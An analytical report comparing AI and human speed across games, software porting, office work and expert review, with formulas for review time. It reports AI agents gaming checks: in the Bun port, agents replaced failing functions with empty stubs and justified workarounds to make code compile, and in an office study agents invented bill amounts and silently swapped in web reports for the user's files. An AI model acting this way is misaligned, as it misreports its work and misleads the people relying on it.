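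He concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but warned that this was harder to prove than many critics thought. Sorting the actions took judgement, because professionals manage their bases during battles. AlphaStar could also see everything its units could see across the map at once, so it didn't have to spend actions moving the game's camera, as people do. In January 2019 MaNa beat a version that had to move a camera, but that version had only half as much training, so the game doesn't settle the question.

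A former semi-professional player, commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, called the whole argument about actions per minute (APM) misguided, because skill at StarCraft is the ability to work out the right actions very fast. On this view, taking away AlphaStar's speed would take away part of its skill. I think this is right about what the game rewards, but it doesn't answer the critics, who wanted to know whether the system had found better strategies. A win that depends on controlling dozens of units at once is weak evidence of that.

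DeepMind limited the next version of AlphaStar to 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues. That is less than half the 50 that the old cap allowed, though the two caps may not count actions in exactly the same way. AlphaStar also had to view the game through a camera. It took about 110 milliseconds to respond to what it saw, and it chose in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later. It would therefore have taken an average of at least 185 milliseconds to notice an unexpected event at a random moment and another 110 to respond, or about 300 in total.

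Under these limits, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public servers and ranked above 99.8% of rated players. TLO, who by then was advising DeepMind and is a co-author of the paper, wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman. AlphaStar's best rating was 6,275, slightly below TLO's 6,336, though the earlier version had won all five of its games against him. The limits may have weakened it, but the two results are hard to compare because TLO had played those five games with a race (one of the game's three factions) that he didn't normally use, and the new version had to handle all three races and several maps.

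Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions with different action limits, in a simplified set-up. Tighter limits made AlphaStar much weaker. Looser limits also made it weaker, possibly because it spent its training perfecting its control of units instead of learning varied strategies. So a system that can act faster may learn to rely on speed. These experiments are not direct evidence about the December matches, which nobody replayed with the same agent at a lower speed. The later version showed that AlphaStar could play at a very high level without the bursts, but it is still unclear what won it the first ten games.

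### Faster reactions, slightly faster laps

Gran Turismo Sophy, a Sony system for the racing game *Gran Turismo Sport*, gives a clearer test of reaction time. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) limited it to ten decisions a second, whereas the game accepts 60 inputs a second from a person. They tried rates from 5 to 60 decisions a second and found no substantial gain above ten.

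A system that acts only ten times a second can still react faster than a person. Sophy could respond to events in 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with an estimated 200 to 250 for top athletes. The researchers therefore trained versions with artificial delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and all three still recorded superhuman lap times. Sophy drove these laps alone, so they don't show whether a delayed version would have beaten people in a race.

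In July 2021 three of the world's best players tried to beat Sophy's lap times, one on each track.

| Track | Human driver's best lap | Sophy's lap | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | 107.964 s | 106.417 s | 1.015 |
| Lago Maggiore | 114.466 s | 114.249 s | 1.002 |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | 194.888 s | 193.080 s | 1.009 |

Sophy reacted about seven to eleven times as fast as a top athlete but completed the laps at most 1.5% faster. Lap times depend mostly on tyres, brakes and engines, which are the same for Sophy and the human drivers.

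Faster laps did not guarantee a win either. At the same July event, a team of four human drivers beat four copies of Sophy by 86 points to 70. Wurman and colleagues then enlarged the network, changed the training and gave Sophy a better mix of practice opponents, and it won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. It still had strategic weaknesses. For example, it overtook at the first opportunity on a straight, which sometimes left its opponent enough room to pass it again.

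### Games that do not wait for a language model

OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Sophy were small networks, each built for one game. AlphaStar needed 55 million weights during play and ran on a single consumer graphics card. The language models behind general-purpose agents are far larger and usually write some text before each action. In desktop tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra took about 15 seconds per step at its low reasoning setting. In that time, Dota 2 would advance about 460 frames, and OpenAI Five could choose around 115 actions for each hero.

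A StarCraft game lasts about ten minutes, which would give Astra time for 39 steps. AlphaStar took thousands of actions in a game. Astra can send several clicks or keystrokes in one step, but the battle it chose them for might be over by the time they arrived. This latency would be a severe handicap in StarCraft but would barely matter in chess, where a typical game has about 40 moves a side and a player taking 15 seconds a move could nearly finish in ten minutes.

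This rough calculation is based on office software, and a model set up for games could write less and respond sooner. It still shows how the formula for an agent's task time changes when the environment keeps moving. A slow step makes a desktop task longer, but in a real-time game it makes the action wrong, because the model chose it for a situation that has passed.

### Who keeps the score

The rules of a game determine who has won, so a program can practice without a person checking each move. In June 2018 OpenAI Five was playing 180 years' worth of games against itself every day, with no person judging the play. Berner and colleagues ran the practice games for the final system at about half normal speed, because their machines could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. This increased the latency of each game but improved the system's overall throughput. The trade-off would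 be much less attractive if a person had to review every game.

Racing is a partial exception, since human stewards decide whether a collision deserves a penalty. The rules are ambiguous and the stewards consider the context, so the game could detect that two cars had touched but not who was to blame. Wurman and colleagues tried to build the stewards' judgement into the training rewards. The more precisely they tried to assign blame, the more aggressively Sophy drove, and stewards and test drivers rejected the results. The researchers eventually penalised Sophy for every collision, whoever caused it, and added further penalties for the worst ones. The game could time Sophy's laps to a thousandth of a second, but people still had to watch the races to judge its conduct. When an AI system writes code or summarises a medical record, most of what matters can't be measured automatically, so someone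 has to read the output.

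## Speed in programming, writing and office work

On self-contained programming tasks, agents seem clearly faster than people. METR says they are typically several times faster, mainly because they take fewer actions. An agent can often write a piece of code in one go, where a person writes some, runs it and changes it, and the agent has fewer things to look up. Many agents also write code much faster than software engineers do. The desktop agents in OSWorld, by contrast, took several times as many steps as their tasks required.

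METR doesn't publish exact times, so readers can't check its claim of "several times". The claim also covers only successful runs on tasks with clear goals, some of them from RE-Bench, a 2024 set of AI research tasks. A program can score the results, so the comparison leaves out the time people would spend reviewing them.

The people compared with the AI systems were skilled but new to the material. METR likens them to new hires or freelancers and thinks an expert would probably need less time. On repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took so much longer than maintainers that an agent several times faster than a contractor might be no faster than a maintainer.

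### The port of Bun

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner took 11 days to rewrite Bun in the Rust language, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Sumner had written the first version in a year, in a language called Zig, and by 2026 it had grown to 535,496 lines. He wanted to move it to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash.

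Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out when the program should release each piece of memory. Sumner read these documents and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 agents were running at once and writing about 1,300 lines a minute. For each file, one agent translated the code, two others looked for errors, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the proposed change, without the translator's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong.

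For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents sharing a copy of the code interfered with each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones and wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

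The main check on the result was Bun's existing test suite. It is written in TypeScript, a separate language, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On one Linux system, the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code into the main version once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and chip, and he confirmed that the tests were really running.

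He also read what he calls "a lot of the code" alongside the original. He could hardly have read all of it, because the port added 1,009,272 lines, and finishing them in 11 days would have meant reading more than one line a second, day and night.

The tests and the reviewing agents missed some errors. By July, users and developers knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and the team had fixed them all. In one case, an agent had left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. The new version fixed 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release.

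Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. On that estimate, the port was about 33 times as fast in calendar time and about 100 times as fast per engineer. But the 11 days only cover the work up to the merge, before the code was released. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, first shipped with the new Bun on 17 June, 45 days after the port began. Measured to that date, the port would be about 8 times as fast in calendar time. Sumner doesn't say whether his one-year estimate includes the work between merging and release, which for the real port included several rounds of security review.

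These ratios are weak evidence, because no team did the port by hand. The year is one engineer's guess, and he says his team would never have spent a year on it. He discloses that he works for Anthropic, which makes the model and bought Bun in December 2025. An engineer whose port had failed would have been less likely to write about it. Porting also suits agents unusually well, since the old code specifies exactly what the new code must do and the tests already exist.

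Willison (2026), an outside programmer, confirmed part of the account. He searched the Claude Code program on his own computer and found the version number of the unreleased Bun and the names of 563 Rust source files, so the port exists and people are using it. One engineer with about $165,000 of model use, at list prices, can move half a million lines of code between languages in days, at least when the tests are this thorough. It is still unknown how much longer a human team would have taken.

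### Sixteen office tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, includes the human comparison that the Bun case lacks. The researchers chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, administrative computation, writing and design, and hired three qualified freelancers for each one (48 runs). Four agents also attempted every task (64 runs). They were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. The freelancers could use any software they liked, including AI tools.

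On the tasks that both sides completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. The paper calls this "88.3% faster", which readers could easily take to mean less than twice as fast. It also gives a range of 88.3 to 96.6% faster, but the upper figure appears to be the reduction in the number of actions. None of these figures includes time for a person to check the agents' work.

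The agents took about 34 actions per task and the freelancers 981. This fits METR's explanation, but the counts exaggerate the gap, because a single action could be typing a short phrase for a person and typing an entire file for an agent. The agents also wrote programs for almost everything, even to design a logo, while the freelancers mostly used ordinary applications with windows and menus.

The agents' work was of lower quality in every category. The table gives average scores from automatic checks at several points in each task, so unfinished work could earn partial credit.

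| Kind of task | Freelancers | Average of four agents | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 82.3% | 52.1% | 71.9% |
| Engineering | 91.7% | 25.0% | 41.7% |
| Administrative computation | 71.5% | 49.3% | 67.4% |
| Writing | 94.4% | 64.6% | 91.7% |
| Design | 91.7% | 60.6% | 65.0% |
| All tasks | 84.6% | 47.3% | 53.0% |

The agents scored low on engineering, although programming is what agents do best. These tasks took place in a simulated office, where the agents had to configure software, start servers and use internal websites. Manus scored zero on the engineering tasks. An agent that writes code quickly can still fail because it can't get the code to run.

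If the scores were chances of success, and people and agents retried each task until they succeeded, the agents' speed ratio over all tasks would fall from 8.8 to about 4.9. Even this overstates the agents' advantage, because some failures would recur on every attempt. The agent that invented amounts for scanned bills could not read the bills, so running it again would probably not have helped. Someone would also have to notice a failure before the task could be retried.

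Some of the failures were hard to notice. One agent had trouble extracting figures from company reports that the user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports and used those instead. The reports were public, which limited the harm, but a user with private files might have received an analysis of the wrong documents. In data analysis, 37.5% of the agents' runs contained wrong calculations, which the researchers warn are difficult to detect. These errors probably occurred because the agents made false assumptions about the instructions.

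The freelancers sometimes did more than the task required. Two of the three who designed a company web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent's page worked only on laptops. So a ratio of 8.5 compares unequal pieces of work, even where both sides passed the checks.

In one case the researchers divided a data analysis between a person and an agent, Manus, which had failed at the task alone because it couldn't navigate to the right files. When a person collected the files first, Manus completed the analysis correctly, and the two together were 68.7% faster than the person alone. If "faster" again means less time, the speed ratio was about 3.2. This is a single demonstration on a task chosen because Manus had failed it in a way that a person could easily fix.

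All four agents date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. The study still shows how far apart speed and quality can be on the same tasks.

### Writing a whole document

A language model running at 100 tokens a second produces words about 75 times as fast as a quick typist, but typing is a small part of writing a report. The writer also has to read the source material, decide what to include, and draft, revise and format the report. An AI agent has to do most of this too.

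Suppose a person takes three hours to produce a 1,000-word report and an agent takes 20 minutes, including the time to read the files. The agent is nine times as fast. If the person then spends 40 minutes checking the agent's report against its sources, the ratio falls to 3. These times are invented, but they show why a ratio of 75 for typing is a poor guide to how soon a usable report will be ready.

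*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* included two writing tasks, a quarterly financial report and a job description for new graduates. Agents came closer to people's scores in writing than in most other kinds of work. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 91.7%, just below the freelancers' 94.4%, while Manus scored 83.3% and ChatGPT Agent only 33.3%. The agents were also generally faster, but the two tasks had only six human runs and eight agent runs, too few to calculate a reliable speed ratio for writing.

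Both documents also had a fairly fixed structure. The researchers say this may partly explain why the agents did well, and that articles and books are more open-ended. The agents still often had trouble delivering the file. They tended to write in formats that are easy for programs to handle and then convert the text into a Word document or slides, and the conversion often failed. Someone waiting for a finished report would count the time spent on this as part of the writing time.

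Agents often write more than anyone needs, which also makes their speed harder to compare with people's. In a February note on its own staff's use of AI, METR (2026) estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. When an agent wrote a long design document, METR counted the time an engineer would need to arrive at the design, but not the time to write such detailed documentation. Including the writing time would have credited the agent with saving hours of work that nobody would have done.

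### Experienced programmers with AI tools

Many programmers use AI while remaining in charge of the work, so the useful comparison for them is how long they take with and without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues made this comparison in a randomised trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. These large projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

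The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, averaging two hours each. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude models from early 2025.

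Each developer submitted the finished work as a pull request, a proposed change that another developer normally reviews before it becomes part of the shared code. The developers reported their own working time, including revisions after review. The reported times therefore include checking the AI's output, but not the time colleagues spent reviewing the pull requests.

Becker and colleagues measured the effect of AI as

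S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and estimated S at 0.19. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Their speed with AI was therefore about 0.84 times their speed without it. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder, and Becker and colleagues used the developers' advance estimates to correct for this.

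The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%. So people can use these tools for many hours and still be wrong about whether they are working faster.

Screen recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, and reading the AI's output. They spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up that output and 4% waiting for it. A model that answered instantly would have saved only the 4%, and the tasks would still have taken roughly 14% longer than without AI.

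The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent time waiting for and reading a lot of code they didn't use. Most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, which may be because an expert already knows what to write and the AI system lacks information about the project's unwritten rules. Inexperience with Cursor is a less likely explanation for the slowdown, because developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount.

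Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. Someone starting a small project, or working on unfamiliar code, might well be faster with AI. The result also comes from tools available in early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* found a similar shift from doing work to checking it. Freelancers who handed whole tasks to AI were 17.7% slower and spent much of their time reviewing and debugging. Those who used AI for a single step were 24.3% faster and mostly kept their usual way of working. But only about a quarter of the 48 human runs involved AI, and three quarters of those used it for a single step. The slowdown is therefore based on about three runs and the speedup on about nine, which is too few to show what usually happens.

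### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported the results in February. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. Each speed ratio in the table is the time taken without AI divided by the time taken with it.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed ratio |
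|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Returning, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| New, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both newer estimates point to a gain, but their intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, so the trial never measured these jobs, which have a speed ratio of 10.

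METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the real gain. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to do the tasks they had to complete without AI. One developer finished none of those tasks.

Agents also made time harder to record. A developer might start an agent on one task and work on something else until it finished. The first task could take longer but need less of the developer's attention, and some participants did not know how much time to report. The trial timed tasks separately, so it was badly suited to measuring a gain in throughput.

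METR believes developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster. It is considering shorter and better-paid trials, and trials in which everyone does the same tasks.

### Surveys and records of use

Asking people directly gives much higher figures. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent estimated AI made them 3 times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. When asked the same question about each date, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

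METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these answers. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Developers in that trial believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they were measured at 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same factor, the survey's figure of 3 should be 2, but nobody knows whether they were wrong by that much.

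METR tried to estimate how much time Claude Code saved seven of its technical staff, using 5,305 records of their work from January 2026. A language model read a summary of each record and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent. The results ranged from about 1.5 for one member of staff to about 13 for another.

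The note treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain. The model's time estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of people's own, but tended to be too long. When staff estimated their own savings on a few days, every estimate was below the calculated figure. People also took on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time.

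Using AI for only part of the day also limits the overall gain. In the note's example, a researcher spends four hours programming with AI at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings. The programming would have taken 16 hours without AI, so the researcher does 20 hours' worth of work in 8 hours, 2.5 times the usual amount.

The person with the highest figure averaged at least 2.3 main agents at a time, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This suggests that much of the largest gain came from doing tasks in parallel, although seven people are too few to confirm this. The note measures a person's time in ten-minute periods, counting only those in which the person typed at least one message to an agent. Each period counted once, even when several agents were running. A programmer who read an agent's code for half an hour without typing anything would add little or nothing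 to the recorded time.

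## How long checking takes and how much of the saving it uses up

METR's records mostly left out reading time, which can be a large part of the time it takes to use AI. To check a document, a person has to read it at least once, and often has to look up facts or redo calculations. Reading speed therefore sets a minimum time for a full check.

### Reading and inspection rates

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300. The rate of 300 often quoted as normal comes partly from tests that used short, easy passages.

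About 19 average readers, reading without a break, could keep up with a model that writes 100 tokens a second, or 4,500 words a minute. It would take 26 slow readers or 15 fast ones. If the model ran day and night and each person read for eight hours a day, it would take 57 average readers.

People can read faster by skimming, but above 1,000 words a minute they lose much of the meaning. Even at that speed, it would take four or five readers to keep up with the model. But much of what a model writes is reasoning that nobody has to read. If only one token in ten belongs to the final answer, two average readers are enough. GPT-6 Astra wrote 680 to 960 words a minute in the desktop tests, so reading all of its output would take three or four people.

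Reading to find errors tends to be slower than ordinary reading. Brysbaert describes several old tests in which students had to find the one word that spoiled the sense of each short paragraph. They read about 309 words a minute on a test with very easy text, 212 on one with college-level text, and between 130 and 154 on another at college level. At 130 words a minute, it would take 35 readers to keep up with the model. The students also knew that every paragraph contained exactly one error, whereas someone checking an AI system's report doesn't know how many errors it has, if any.

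Code inspection is usually measured in lines per hour, and rules of thumb for careful inspection allow a few hundred at most. The figures here assume 200, a round number for illustration, not a measured average. At about ten tokens a line, the model writes 36,000 lines an hour, enough to occupy 180 inspectors. One person inspecting 200 lines an hour would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work, to inspect the million lines added in the port of Bun. At 400 lines an hour, the model would still occupy 90 inspectors, and the port would take one person about 2,500 hours.

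### When checking is easier than doing

Some answers are much quicker to check than to find. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes 23 divisions if you try each prime in turn, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. A completed sudoku is also quick to check, because the checker only has to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit once. In both cases the rules for a correct answer are exact, and the answer contains everything needed to apply them.

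Checking a programming task can be quick if there is a good test. The agent may spend an hour finding a repair, and the test shows within seconds whether the repair works. But a test only covers the situations that someone thought to include. If the agent also wrote the test, a person has to read it to find out whether it tests the right thing. Errors are less likely to get through when a computer can check a mathematical proof step by step, though a person still has to confirm that the statement proved is the one they wanted.

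The same answer can be easy or hard to check, depending on what is being claimed about it. Take a delivery route that visits ten towns and returns to the start. A person can check its length by adding up ten distances. The simplest way to check that no route is shorter is to compare it with every other route, and there are 181,440 possible round trips. An agent that recommends the best supplier, or the cheapest way to build something, is likewise claiming that no alternative is better. The recommendation may be one line long, but a reviewer has to consider the alternatives to confirm it.

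Reports can take almost as long to check as to write, because most of the evidence is outside the report. In the invented example used earlier, a person writes a 1,000-word report in three hours and an agent writes it in 20 minutes. Reading the report takes about four minutes. If it contains 30 factual claims and each takes the reviewer three minutes to find in the source files, that adds 90 minutes. To find out whether the agent left out something important, the reviewer would also have to read the sources, which takes another 84 minutes if they total 20,000 words.

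The full check takes 178 minutes, so with the agent's 20 minutes the report takes 198 minutes, while the person could have written it in 180. Some of the checking work overlaps, since a reviewer who has just read the sources will find the claims faster. The reviewer could also check fewer claims. The 40-minute check assumed earlier gave a speed ratio of 3 instead of 0.9, mostly because it was less thorough.

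### The GDPval calculation

In OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt at it. These averages cover the 220 tasks for which the paper estimates how much time a model could save. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work.

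OpenAI announced that its models did such tasks about 100 times faster than experts. As The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge work* points out, that counts only the time the model spends running. Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what happens when an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

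T₁ = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the time the expert would need without AI, and w is the win rate, which here stands for the chance that the model's work is good enough to use.

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts, so M is about 4.5 minutes. Its win rate was 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, and the speed ratio falls from 90 to 1.12. The expert spends 109 of the 360 minutes on review and an average of 246 on redoing tasks that GPT-5 did badly.

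The expert could also ask the model to try again. Each attempt costs M + R, and it takes an average of 1/w attempts to get an acceptable one, so an expert who keeps trying until the model succeeds will spend

T = (M + R)/w

For GPT-5, this is 113.5/0.39, or 291 minutes, and the speed ratio is 1.39. The table shows the speed ratios for the four models that Patwardhan and colleagues analysed.

| Model | Win rate | Model alone | With review, one try | With review, repeated tries |
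|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The models' ranking reverses when review time is included. GPT-4o produced its work in just over a minute, but an expert using it would have taken longer than one working without it. Retrying added to the delay, because an acceptable result took eight attempts on average and each attempt needed nearly two hours of review.

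### Break-even and ceiling

The formula for one try shows how good a model must be before it saves any time. Using it is worthwhile if T₁ is less than H, that is, if

M + R + (1 − w)H < H

Subtracting H from both sides and rearranging gives

w > (M + R)/H

For GPT-5 the right-hand side is 113.5/404, or 28%. A model with a win rate below this takes more time to review than it saves.

Repeated tries have the same break-even point, since (M + R)/w is less than H under exactly the same condition. For an expert who gives up after n tries and then does the task alone, the formula from Patwardhan and colleagues can be written as

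Tₙ = p(M + R)/w + (1 − p)H

where p = 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ is the chance that at least one of the n tries succeeds. This is a weighted average of the time with unlimited tries and the time without AI. More tries move the average towards (M + R)/w, which helps if the model is above the break-even point and hurts if it is below. For GPT-5, allowing a second try raises the ratio from 1.12 to 1.21, and a third raises it to 1.28.

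There is also a ceiling. Suppose a future model finished instantly and its work was always acceptable. M would be 0 and w would be 1, leaving only the review time, so the speed ratio would be

H/R = 404/109 ≈ 3.7

A better model cannot raise the ratio above 3.7 if an expert still spends 109 minutes reviewing every output. The limit was lower, at 2.4, for the radiotherapy outlines described earlier, because checking and correcting them took a larger share of the time needed to draw them by hand.

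A faster model would make hardly any difference at GPT-5's win rate. If GPT-5 had finished instantly, the ratio would have risen only from 1.12 to 1.14. Halving the review time would have raised it to 1.32.

### What the averages leave out

The 109 minutes come from grading, which differs from an ordinary review. Graders were given the request, the reference files and at least two unlabelled pieces of work to rank, usually one by an expert and one by a model. Patwardhan and colleagues used the time each grader took on first seeing a task. Someone reviewing a model's work on their own project would already know the request and have only one document to read, so they might be quicker. But they would have no expert version to compare it with, and they would have to decide whether the work was fit to use. That might take longer than ranking, because a grader can often see which of two spreadsheets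 is better without tracing every figure in either. It is hard to say whether an ordinary review would be faster or slower overall.

The 404-minute figure is less certain than it looks, because the experts reported their own times and other experts only checked whether these seemed right. A separate table in the paper gives an average of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, with a median of 5 hours. Using 9.49 hours as H would raise the ceiling from 3.7 to 5.2.

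Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is unfair to the models in some ways. Someone often reviews an expert's work too, and the formula leaves this out. If that review also took 109 minutes, GPT-5's ratio for one try would rise to 1.20 and the ceiling to 4.7. The formula for repeated tries also assumes that nobody learns between attempts. In practice, the expert would change the request to correct what went wrong, and would review the second version faster.

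The standard for acceptable work was also high, since the model had to do at least about as well as an experienced professional. When other experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29% of its attempts as bad or catastrophic and about 23% as better than the professional's, which left about 48% that were usable but weaker. If a firm accepted everything except the bad and catastrophic work, it would have to redo only about 18% of all tasks, and GPT-5's speed ratio would be about 2.2.

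Another omission makes the models look better than they were. The formula multiplies the average failure rate by the average human time, but win rates were highest on tasks that took experts less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. It therefore underestimates how long the failures take to redo. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks and 20% of nine-hour tasks, with equal numbers of each. The average failure rate is 60% and the average task takes five hours, so a firm would expect to spend an average of 3 hours per task on redoing failures. The true average is 3.8 hours, because most of the failures are long tasks. A firm that knew this could give the model only the short tasks, but it would then have to weigh the review time against a shorter human time, H.

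GDPval's requests are also unusually complete, with the background a professional would need. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The formula doesn't include the time it takes to write a full request. GPT-5 saved an average of 44 minutes per task with a single try, so an expert who spent more than 44 minutes explaining the task would have saved nothing.

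Finally, the formula assumes that the reviewer always makes the right decision. GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time about which piece of work was better, though much of that disagreement may concern style. A reviewer who accepts bad work saves time in the formula but may lose far more later. About 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts were rated catastrophic, for reasons such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that their analysis doesn't include the consequences of such mistakes.

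### The same sum with newer models

Win rates have risen a great deal since GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reports that graders rated GPT-5.2's work better than or equal to the expert's on 70.9% of tasks. On the same measure, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, notes that the public leaderboard gives wins alone and wins plus ties separately, so it matters which one goes into the formula. Patwardhan and colleagues define w as wins only, but their figure of 39% for GPT-5 almost certainly includes ties, because OpenAI's later announcement gives GPT-5 38.8% for wins and ties together. The new figures can therefore replace it in the formula.

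OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 gives no time per GDPval task. If it took 4.5 minutes, like GPT-5, and review still took 109, the expected time for one try would be

4.5 + 109 + 0.151 × 404 ≈ 174 minutes

GPT-5.5's speed ratio would be 2.3, or 3.0 with repeated tries. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 gives 1.7 and 2.5. If GPT-5.5 needed 30 minutes per task instead, its ratios would fall to 2.0 and 2.5.

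With GPT-5, the expert spent more than twice as long redoing failed tasks as reviewing. With GPT-5.5, review takes 109 of the 174 minutes and redoing takes 61. Better models have made review the most time-consuming step, and further gains in quality can't reduce review time. Raising the win rate from 84.9% to 100% would increase the ratio for one try from 2.3 to 3.6. Halving review time would raise it almost as much, to 3.4, without any improvement in the model.

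These ratios are rough. The review time dates from 2025, and experts might check a newer model's work faster because it has fewer obvious faults, or more slowly because the remaining errors are harder to find. The win rates are OpenAI's own. *GPT 5.5 Capabilities and Reactions* points out that Claude Opus 4.7 scored well above GPT-5.4 on GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, while OpenAI's results put GPT-5.4 ahead. The disagreement hardly affects this calculation, since OpenAI's win rates for the two models give ratios of 2.1 and 2.2.

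This calculation is harder to repeat for later models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives only GDPval-AA scores for this kind of work. These are Elo ratings that compare models with each other, so they don't measure how often a model's work matches a human expert's.

### Queues

All these calculations assume that a reviewer is free as soon as the model finishes. One copy of GPT-5 could produce a GDPval document every 4.5 minutes, and each took 109 minutes to review, so if a single copy ran continuously, its documents would have to wait unless at least 24 reviewers were checking them.

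Consider a reviewer who can handle 10 items a day. In the simplest model of a queue, items arrive at random, review times vary at random around their average, and the reviewer takes the items in order. The average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is

W = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of items the reviewer can handle per day and λ is the number that arrive.

| Items arriving per day | Average time until reviewed | Average number waiting or in review |
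|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

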